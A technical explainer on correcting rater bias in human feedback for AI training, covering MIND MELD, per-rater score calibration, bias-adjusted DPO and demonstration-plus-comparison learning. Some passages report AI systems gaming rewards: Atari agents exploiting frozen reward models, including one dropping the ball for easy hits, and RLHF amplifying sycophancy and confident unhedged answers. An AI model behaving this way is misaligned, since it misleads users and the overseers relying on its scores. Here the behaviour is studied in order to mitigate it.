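The network could ignore w and learn one average correction for everybody, which is how Kim and Kim saw VPL fail. To discourage this, Schrum and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct w from the predicted gap d̂ and the first network's summary of the steering, z. The reconstruction gives a lower bound on the mutual information between w and the other two, which is how much they reveal about w:

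I(w; z, d̂) ≥ E[log q(w | z, d̂)] + H(w)

Here q is the second network's estimate and H(w) is the entropy of w. Training increases the right-hand side, which makes w more likely to capture differences in style that show up in the steering and its correction.

In an earlier paper, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) tested the approach on simulated teachers whose faults they had chosen. The learned values of w separated teachers who turned too far from those who turned too little, and those who turned early from those who turned late. The correction improved the teachers' steering by 55% on simulated tasks that the network had not trained on.

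### How much of the correction was personal?

In the main study, 42 new people with an average age of 22 completed the calibration drives. Each then taught the car a harder course using all three methods, in random order, with 12 attempts per method. The car's average distance from the ball at the end of an attempt was 20.4 with MIND MELD, 24.8 with DAgger and 28.2 with behavioural cloning. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, and every participant's car had reached it at least once by the seventh attempt. With each of the other methods, some participants' cars never reached it in 12 attempts.

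The correction improved the new people's steering by 37.6%, compared with 55% for the 76 people in the training group. Both figures come from the calibration drives, because the new course had no best steering angles to compare with. People who tended to steer late benefited most relative to DAgger. Participants also trusted the MIND MELD car more than the DAgger car and found it less work to teach, though they did the same job with both.

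These results don't show that each person needed their own correction, since most people might make similar mistakes. Schrum (2023), in *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested this by giving each participant somebody else's w, chosen at random, and retraining the car. The average distance rose from 20.4 to 22.2, which is still better than DAgger's 24.8. So roughly 40% of the gain over DAgger depended on having the right person's w. Even that may overstate the benefit of personalizing, because a designer with no personal data would use the average w, which might do better than a random stranger's.

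The method tolerates some error in its targets, and still beat DAgger when Schrum shifted the "best" angles by 15%. But the choice of target determines what counts as a mistake. The *MIND MELD* project page describes the best steering as taking the shortest obstacle-free path to the goal. Someone who likes to leave more room around obstacles would seem to turn the wheel too far, and the system would remove part of that preference. Schrum lists distinguishing preferences from poor teaching as future work.

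The evidence is also limited to one simulator and a course that resembled the calibration drives. The project page suggests that people could one day calibrate a household robot by teaching it to pick up and push blocks before teaching it to clean. That would require a person's errors in teaching the block tasks to resemble their errors in teaching cleaning, which the study didn't test.

### Coaching the person instead

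If the system silently corrects a person's steering, that person has no reason to improve, and the next robot they teach may not correct them. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) therefore used w to give people advice.

They added a part to the network that predicts from w how much the person over- or under-turns the wheel and how early or late they turn it. This made each person's w interpretable. The researchers divided the earlier participants into quarters by the size of their error. A new person whose error fell in the best quarter was told that their feedback was good, and one in the worst quarter was told to turn the wheel a lot more or a lot less.

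Schrum describes a first study in which 27 people, in three groups of nine, repeated the calibration drives four times. The group that got honest advice about how far to turn improved, the group that got deliberately bad advice became worse, and the group that got no advice hardly changed. However, people who turned the wheel more accurately tended to time their turns less well. In a second study, with 39 people, those who got advice on both how far and when to turn improved overall.

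Schrum and colleagues report that coaching also helped the car learn new tasks (p = 0.045). By then, another network was updating each person's w from their latest steering, their earlier w's and the advice they had received. This network didn't need the best steering angles, so people didn't have to repeat the calibration drives after every piece of advice.

### From steering to rewards

MIND MELD trains a policy without estimating a reward. The policy uses camera images and the car's motion to choose a steering angle. It can drive courses like the ones it was trained on, but it doesn't estimate how much worse it is to clip an obstacle than to arrive late.

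One could infer a reward by passing the corrected steering to a method that learns rewards from demonstrations, with a β fitted to the remaining errors. The reward could then partly reflect the planner that supplied the best angles. The design limits this risk somewhat because the correcting network receives only the person's steering, with no information about the road. It can change the size and timing of a turn, but it can't redirect the car along the planner's route.

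Other feedback types need a different kind of calibration. For steering, it is enough to know the best action. A reward model also has to learn how much better one option is than another, so the calibration tasks need known rewards, in known units. And a comparison is a single choice, which a system can't shift by a few degrees. The distortion has to go inside the choice formula instead. If g(A) is how good option A seems to this person, then

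P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[g(A) − g(B)])).

The designer would use tasks where the true reward is known to learn how g differs from it, then assume the same difference when inferring an unknown reward. MIND MELD doesn't test whether this works.

Ratings are the easiest type of feedback to correct because a system can shift and rescale them, much as it can a steering angle.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

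*PEBS* describes a method of this kind for language models. It starts from a reward model that developers have already trained on everybody's preferences, and fits a straight line for each rater:

score = a × reward + c + noise

The slope a is how many rating points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset c is the score they give an answer with zero reward.

The owner and the neighbour gave the robot's straight route 6 and 9 out of 10, or 60 and 90 on a scale of 100. If the owner has a slope of 10 and an offset of 30, the score of 60 corresponds to a reward of (60 − 30)/10 = 3. If the neighbour has a slope of 5 and an offset of 75, the score of 90 corresponds to the same reward, (90 − 75)/5 = 3. In that case, they agree about the route and differ only in how they use the scale.

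Unlike MIND MELD, this method has no known right answers. It compares each rater with the shared reward model, so it measures how a rater differs from the group and can't detect a bias that everyone shares.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, which is why the method shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the population's. For the slope, it needs two variances. V is the sampling variance of one rater's fitted slope:

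V = σ² / (n × variance of the rewards this rater scored),

where n is the number of ratings and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other, τ², measures how much the true slopes differ between raters. The fitted slopes vary more than the true ones, because each contains an estimation error, so the method takes their variance and subtracts the average V. The weight on the rater's own slope is then

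ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

and the final slope is ω × (own slope) + (1 − ω) × (population slope).

For a rater with a fitted slope of 6, in a population with an average slope of 4 and τ² = 4, the result depends on V:

| V | ω | Final slope | Expected squared error: own slope | Population slope | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

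The blend has an expected squared error of ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ², and the formula gives the ω that minimizes this error. V is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the rater with V = 12 would need about 12 times as many ratings to reach V = 1.

*PEBS* tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. The error is the typical distance between a predicted score and the real one, on ratings that the method had not used for fitting:

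| Method | Error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage added only 0.4 points to the gain from separate lines, but it let them work with far fewer ratings. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line; with it, they did better from five. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the single one. Error fell by 8.6%, from 25.52 to 23.33, so a typical prediction was still off by about 23 points.

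### Better scores, same ranking

The personal lines did not improve predictions of which of two answers a rater would prefer. Accuracy was 68.34% both with them and with the single line. This is because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. If r(A) is greater than r(B), then a·r(A) + c is greater than a·r(B) + c. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and it was close to zero.

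In the comparison formula, c cancels and a multiplies the gap between the rewards, as β does. A rater who uses a narrow range of scores therefore looks the same in that formula as one who chooses carelessly.

The adjustment can matter when a system uses the size of rewards and not just their order, as language-model training does. In one experiment, *PEBS* relabelled preference data with the adjusted rewards and retrained two language models on it with DPO. Their accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training data rose by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points, though the first figure comes from a single training run.

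Most of the improvement on PRISM came from adjusting each person's offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. This adjustment helps even when the rewards are randomly scrambled, so it depends little on the reward model. If one rater averages 80 and another averages 50, predicting each rater's own average beats predicting 65 for both, regardless of the answers. Adjusting the slopes as well reduced the error by about one more percentage point, and only this part required real rewards.

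The slope is also hard to interpret. A fitted slope equals the correlation between a rater's scores and the rewards, times the spread of the scores, divided by the spread of the rewards. So a rater can have a shallow slope because they share the group's tastes but use half the scale, or because they use the whole scale but want something different. Stretching the scores makes sense only in the first case. On PRISM, *PEBS* attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in values, so treating it as a difference in scale use could misrepresent what some raters want.

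Shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It pulls raters with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so if many of them come from under-represented groups, the method will understate unusual views that are real. Demographics are no substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a detectable link with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

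The method helped less in two further tests. In a stricter test on PRISM that held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%, compared with 8.1% for P-GenRM, a rival method that sorts raters into learned types. On MultiPref, where people rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another on a five-point scale, the improvement was only 0.5%, because these ratings don't fit the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

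The method increased the error with some other base models, the pretrained models from which developers build reward models. This happened on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers for five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so *PEBS* treated the five qualities as five raters. With reward models trained to score coherence, the method cut the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The scores from the two failing reward models were bunched closely together. This could explain the failures, since the formula for V suggests that a slope fitted to nearly constant rewards is very unreliable, but *PEBS* doesn't establish the cause. On real raters, in PRISM and in a set of harm ratings called PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three reward models tested.

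### Does a person's distortion stay the same?

A correction learned from a person's earlier feedback helps later only if the person still errs in the same way. The PRISM data give some evidence that people do. When *PEBS* fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the improvement fell only from 8.6% to 7.6%. The nine people in the coaching study who got no advice also kept steering in much the same way over four rounds.

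But coaching changed people's behavior within a single session, which would make an old correction harmful. If the rug's owner learns to turn the dial the right amount, a system that still divides by 1.5 will record a correct turn of 30 degrees as 20.

A check that asks people the same question twice is harder to interpret than it seems. Preferences between answers seem less stable than the similarity scores in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their choices between answers after three days, and they favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The paper's later tests left out slight preferences because they were too unstable.

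Random mistakes alone could produce that 68%, even if nobody's bias had changed. If someone picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, they will give the same answer both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. To detect a changing bias, a researcher has to check whether the changed answers lean in one direction.

Some inconsistency does skew ratings in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined PRISM and PluriHarms, the two datasets on which the personal lines worked best. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. A personal offset could correct part of this skew, but it would treat answers from people with no settled opinion as a stable habit. The paper argues that developers should check whether raters have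 stable preferences before personalising a reward model to them.

People's accuracy can also change as they tire. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine image annotators who had passed a dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The researchers were looking for such cases, so this doesn't show how common they are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A correction fitted to the early-morning readings would miss many of the late-morning false alarms.

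Working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a share f of the choices comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of picking such an answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many raters the developer hires.

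That small shift can grow in training. Under the comparison formula, it adds ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, to the reward gap between the two answers. In the ideal solution for the last stage of RLHF, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

This is still a hypothesis that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested by measuring the effect, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare answers. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices didn't drift within sessions after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions. If the effect is real and all raters share it, personal lines would not remove it.

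A system can try to track changes in a person's reliability. Mou and colleagues built one that decides whether to pass each case to a human expert, using a network whose input is the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It outperformed systems that assumed constant reliability in tests with simulated experts, some of which were based on the accuracy curves of real annotators. However, it only adjusts how much to rely on the expert and doesn't correct the expert's errors. It also needs feedback afterwards on whether the expert was right. For raters, a developer could get the same information by scattering questions with known answers through each session.

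Keeping a correction up to date makes it less precise. If the system uses only the more recent half of a person's ratings, V roughly doubles. In the example above, raising V from 1 to 2 lowers ω from 0.8 to 0.67, so the system relies more on the population average and the final slope falls from 5.6 to 5.3.

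## Removing raters' bias toward a feature of the answer

A personal slope and offset adjust all of a rater's scores in the same way, so they can't correct for a rater who gives extra credit to answers with a particular feature, such as length, bullet points or a certain kind of name in the signature. In comparisons, this bias makes answers with the feature win more often.

Raters' bias toward longer or formatted answers can be strong. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified raters compared language models' answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, beat unformatted ones about as often. Other datasets show much less of this bias. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026),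 preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

Raters may prefer a longer answer even if it is no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to medical questions tended to be longer even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety. People may also be unaware of what sways them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the ratings of 1,396 people in PRISM, who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Features the survey didn't mention, such as length and formatting, predicted ratings at least as well as text-based measures of the qualities it did mention.

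### Why a shared bias grows in training

Suppose two raters judge many pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. If one rater adds a point for length and the other subtracts one, the first picks the long answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. Their combined votes split evenly, so the reward model learns no preference for length. If both add a point, the long answer wins 73% of the time and the reward model scores it a point higher.

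Training then magnifies that one-point difference in reward, as it would the small shift from stressed raters. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, so a model that began by writing long answers half the time would almost never write a short one. Real training usually stops far short of this solution but moves in the same direction.

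Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Training makes the feature more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/λ) is higher among the starting model's answers that have it than among those that don't. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can make the feature more common even if answers that have it get a lower reward on average.

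They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For 30% to 40% of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the user. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

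### A bias term for each rater

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, tries to keep such a bias out of the trained model. It builds on BARP, a 2024 model for ranking items from the comparisons of biased judges. The developer first declares a feature. Let d(y) be 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k then judges as if the reward were

r(x,y) + θₖ·d(y),

where θₖ is that rater's bias. A positive θₖ favours the feature and a negative one counts against it. Putting this perceived reward into the comparison formula gives

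P(k picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,A) − r(x,B) + θₖ·(d(A) − d(B))])).

The bias term is zero when both answers have the feature or neither does, so it matters only in mixed pairs, where exactly one answer has the feature.

DPO replaces each reward with λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ·log Z(x), where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The log Z(x) terms still cancel, because the bias term doesn't contain Z(x). The expression in square brackets becomes

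λ·log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − λ·log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] + θₖ·(d(A) − d(B)).

The bias term is added to the reward, so it stays unchanged when the reward is written in terms of π. If it multiplied the reward of only answers with the feature, a log Z(x) term would remain. BA-DPO fits π and the θs together, then keeps only π. If every θ is fixed at zero, BA-DPO is ordinary DPO.

The bias term changes how much the model learns from each comparison. In DPO, the size of the update is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. At the start of training this is 0.5 for every pair. For a rater with θₖ = 1, BA-DPO changes it as follows:

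| Rater's choice | Weight at the start |
|---|---|
| The answer with the feature | 0.27 |
| The answer without the feature | 0.73 |
| Either answer, when both or neither have the feature | 0.50 |

When a rater likes long answers, their vote against the long answer therefore counts for much more than a vote for it.

### What the votes can't determine

Suppose answer A has the feature, answer B doesn't, and two raters judge the pair many times. Two different accounts of the raters predict the same votes:

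| True reward of A minus B | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Rater 1 picks A | Rater 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 62% | 82% |
| +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 62% | 82% |

In the first account, B is the better answer and both raters are biased toward A. In the second, A is better and only rater 2 is biased. Both accounts give sums of 0.5 and 1.5 in the comparison formula, so more votes won't show which one is correct. The votes do show that rater 2's bias is 1 point higher than rater 1's.

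Ferrara and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If some rewards and biases fit the votes as well as possible, you can add any constant c to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtract c from every rater's bias, without worsening the fit. The votes determine everything else, except the shifts in reward that ordinary DPO can't detect either. This is because, for each rater who judged a given mixed pair, the votes determine the sum of the reward gap and that rater's bias. If the gap rises by c, the biases of all those raters must fall by c. The bias of anyone who judged another mixed pair with one of them must also fall by c, and so on through the whole group.

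The proof requires that such shared pairs link all the raters, directly or through other raters. Otherwise each unlinked group of raters has its own unknown constant. A rater's bias also has no finite best estimate if the rater chose the answer with the feature in every mixed pair.

This is the earlier problem of separating a real wish for length from a bias toward it. Having several raters shows how they differ, but not whether the preference for length they share is a real wish or a bias. That distinction greatly affects the trained model. In the table, the two accounts differ by 1 point in the true gap, so with λ = 0.1 their ideal models differ by a factor of about 22,000 in the odds of giving A rather than B.

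### Choosing the anchor

Someone has to choose the constant. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice the anchor and describe two main options.

One anchor is to keep the feature as common as it was in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar rule for sycophancy, a penalty just large enough to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In BA-DPO, this anchor comes from the training setup. The model starts at π₀ with every θ at zero, and training on the votes then increases the sum of the shared bias and the model's own preference for the feature. The loss depends only on this sum, so whichever part learns faster accounts for most of the increase. Ferrara and colleagues gave the biases a much higher learning rate than the model, so most of the increase goes into the biases.

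The result therefore depends on tuning. In one check, they quadrupled the language model's learning rate, and the share of the bias that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for one feature and from 84% to 55% for another.

The other option is to set a target rate t. If p is the model's current rate, the reward adjustment for the feature is

c = λ × (log[t/(1 − t)] − log[p/(1 − p)]).

For a model that signs 96.7% of its answers with a woman's name, reaching 50% with λ = 0.1 requires c = 0.1 × (0 − 3.38), or about −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to models that DPO had already biased, using the models' own answers and no new votes. The calculated adjustment produced only about two thirds of the intended shift in log-odds, so they calibrated a larger one, which lowered the rate for women's names from 96% to 50% and the rate for names associated with Black people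 from 99% to 47%.

A target makes sense for names, where an even split is a reasonable standard of fairness. Length has no comparable standard, so Ferrara and colleagues keep the starting model as the anchor for it. They say the choices of anchor and feature are both normative and should involve the people affected.

### Planted biases and real raters

To test the method where they knew the biases, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to about 7,000 pairs of answers. The first names came from published lists that associate names with gender and race. Sixty simulated raters then voted, with biases averaging about 1 point toward women's names and about 1 point toward names associated with Black people. The table shows the probability that each trained model gave to such names:

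| Model | Women's names | Names associated with Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, start | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Small model, DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Small model, BA-DPO | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Larger model, start | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Larger model, DPO | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Larger model, BA-DPO | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Across both models and two versions of the method, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. When a separate reward model scored the answers without their signatures, the scores showed no loss of quality. However, the test favours BA-DPO because the simulated raters followed the formula that the method assumes.

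The version in the table used a single bias per feature for all raters. Adding a personal deviation for each rater changed the trained model's rates by only about 0.01, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer and so can't learn differences between raters. The personal estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases. On the small model, they correctly predicted 75% of new votes in pairs that differed in the racial association of the name, compared with 65% for the single shared bias. They could help a developer find unusual raters, but removing the shared bias didn't require them.

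The true biases of the real raters in MultiPref are unknown, so Ferrara and colleagues measured how long the answers became and how well the trained model predicted votes it hadn't seen. The last column below is the model's accuracy on pairs that differed clearly in length minus its accuracy on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model has learned the raters' preference for longer answers.

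| Small model | Average length in tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 289 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.02 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus deviations | 335 | 0.00 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening on both this model and the larger one. It also removed most of the accuracy gap on this model and reduced the gap on the larger one from 0.09 to between 0.03 and 0.05. It is harder to tell whether the shorter answers were as good, because the reward model used to evaluate them tended to give longer answers higher scores.

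Two biases that are equally strong in the votes can grow by different amounts in training. The raters favoured Markdown about as much as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown. DPO did create an accuracy gap of 0.07 on formatting, which BA-DPO closed on the small model and halved on the larger one.

### Why separate biases learn slowly

The obvious way to set up BA-DPO is to give each rater an independent θₖ. On MultiPref, this removed only 17% of the lengthening.

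This happens because independent θs learn more slowly than a single shared bias. Suppose m raters supply equal shares of the data, and let G be the average gradient from their comparisons. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves a single shared bias by η·G in magnitude, because every mixed pair contributes to it. Each independent θₖ learns only from its own rater's share, so the average of the θs moves by η·G/m. With 227 raters, that is 227 times slower. Ferrara and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the steps, and they estimate that this reduces the factor to about 3.5. The language model can still learn much of the shared bias before the θs do.

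With the raters' identities shuffled at random, the method removed 16% of the bias, almost the same as with the true identities. The method's ability to tell raters apart therefore did not explain the poor result. Writing θₖ as a shared bias plus a personal deviation solved the problem, because the shared part is then estimated from all the raters' feedback.

### Features that nobody declared

BA-DPO removes only the biases that developers declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender association of names but not the racial one, the probability of names associated with Black people stayed at 0.99. The correction for gender also removed only 28% of the shift instead of 89%. The model could satisfy the undeclared racial bias by choosing Black women's names, which kept the rate of women's names high.

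Corrections built for length alone have the same weakness. R-DPO adds a length penalty to the DPO formula. In the table above, it removed more of the added length than BA-DPO did, but its accuracy gap turned negative because the model had begun to prefer the shorter answer. With the penalty at its published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, from 62% under DPO. SamPO, which compares the same number of tokens from each answer, made answers longer than DPO did.

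Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar shift when they trained a language model against a reward model and added a length penalty. With the strongest penalty:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens
- the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

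The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. This is probably because hedging takes words, so a model trained to be brief drops its qualifications, and reward models score the result as confident.

Newer methods model length more carefully. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) learns a curve relating length to reward instead of assuming a straight line. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to reward-model training that discourages dependence on length, and this worked better than a simple length penalty. Ferrara and colleagues describe other reward models that have a separate output for length, which developers discard before training the language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, but still leaves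 out any feature nobody thought to include.

It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over all the answers in one test set. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. On a set of maths problems, all five models tested favoured longer ones.

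They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or removes something useful, even if the true rewards are known. Training produces new answers outside that set, which depend on the starting model. The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward, then check the new answers' quality and other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed reported enough to pass this test. BA-DPO, which came later, wouldn't pass either, because its experiments measured neither confidence nor sycophancy.

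### When length is part of quality

An answer may be long because it contains more. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) scored reports from AI research agents against lists of specific criteria. For two of the three agents, longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28, which the paper attributes partly to longer reports meeting more of the criteria. A correction that treats every preference for a longer answer as bias would penalise that extra content.

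On MultiPref, BA-DPO estimated a shared length bias of about 0.8 for the small model. Counting every win for the longer answer as bias would have given 0.99. The votes aren't enough to tell whether the difference is credit that long answers deserved.

Answers of known quality can provide the missing evidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on two kinds of pair. In one, the longer answer was the original plus filler. In the other, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the complete one. A judge biased toward length would prefer the longer answer in both kinds, while a judge of quality would prefer it only when the shorter one was cut off. Claude came closest to judging by quality. It slightly preferred the answers without filler, and it picked the complete answer over the cut-off one 96% of the time.

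*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, using maths answers that become wordier but stay correct. It aims to stop length from affecting the scores of equally correct answers, while still letting a longer answer score higher for being right. An older reward model scored wordier answers higher, but some of the newest ones scored them lower.

Pairs like these could also set BA-DPO's anchor for human raters. If filler adds nothing, the true gap is zero, and a rater who picks the padded answer 60% of the time has a bias of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This assumes people respond to filler as they do to other kinds of length, which may be wrong for someone who likes detail but hates padding. Ferrara and colleagues suggest instead setting the anchor from a small set of judgements by raters known to be unbiased, but leave this to future work.

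Even a well-chosen anchor gives everyone the same correction, though some people want longer answers than others. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight people gave to length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. The ratings alone revealed little about an individual's taste, because half the participants had six conversations or fewer. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points.

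## Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons

A second type of feedback can sometimes supply information that a person's original feedback never contained and that no correction could recover. According to Baur and colleagues, most work that combines feedback types trains a system on demonstrations first, then uses comparisons to refine what it has learned.

### What each type leaves open

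A demonstration covers only the situations the person went through. If the rug's owner steers the robot round the rug once, the robot doesn't learn what to do when somebody has left a bag on that route. The owner must also be able to do the task, and a robot that only imitates can't do much better than its demonstrator. Even a skilled demonstration can differ from what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

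Comparisons avoid these problems but carry little information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, and it is informative only if the options differ in a way that matters. An untrained robot might shuffle around near its starting square in both clips, and the owner's choice would then reveal nothing about the rug or the goal.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used each type to make up for the other's weakness. Their agents learned video games without seeing the score:

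1. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate them through a training rule that values the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin.
2. The agent played, and a rater compared pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some runs, the system added comparisons that nobody had made. It paired each of the agent's first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as preferred. This turned 500 comparisons into 1,500.
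4. The system trained a reward model on all the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The agent trained on the reward model's scores while new comparisons kept arriving, up to a total of 6,800. The imitation rule stayed in force throughout.

In most runs, the rater was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. The table shows average scores with all 6,800 comparisons. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

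| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
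| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no points, so the rater has no reason to prefer either clip. An agent that starts by imitating an expert reaches places where the clips differ. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. One recorded episode was often enough for a clear improvement, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

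Adding comparisons to imitation also helped a lot, and about 1,000 of them were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The main exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the agent much worse unless the system also used automatic comparisons.

In Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the demonstrator played badly, and agents that learned from comparisons alone did at least as well as those that also had demonstrations.

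### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from their best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. They saw no lasting exploitation of this kind when comparisons continued during training, because the rater saw clips of the behaviour and gave answers that corrected the reward model.

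Continued feedback helps only if the rater wants what the designer wants. Agents trained with feedback from human contractors did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than agents trained with the simulated rater. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but they also had consistent biases. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

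### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

The Atari agents copied the demonstrations directly. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, in which a robot instead uses demonstrations as evidence about the reward, then asks questions to narrow down what remains uncertain.

DemPref assumes that a trajectory ξ has reward w·Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) is a list of features, such as a robot arm's average distance from its target, and w gives the unknown weight of each feature. After the demonstrations, the robot's belief about w is

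b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D × w·[the sum of Φ over the demonstrations]),

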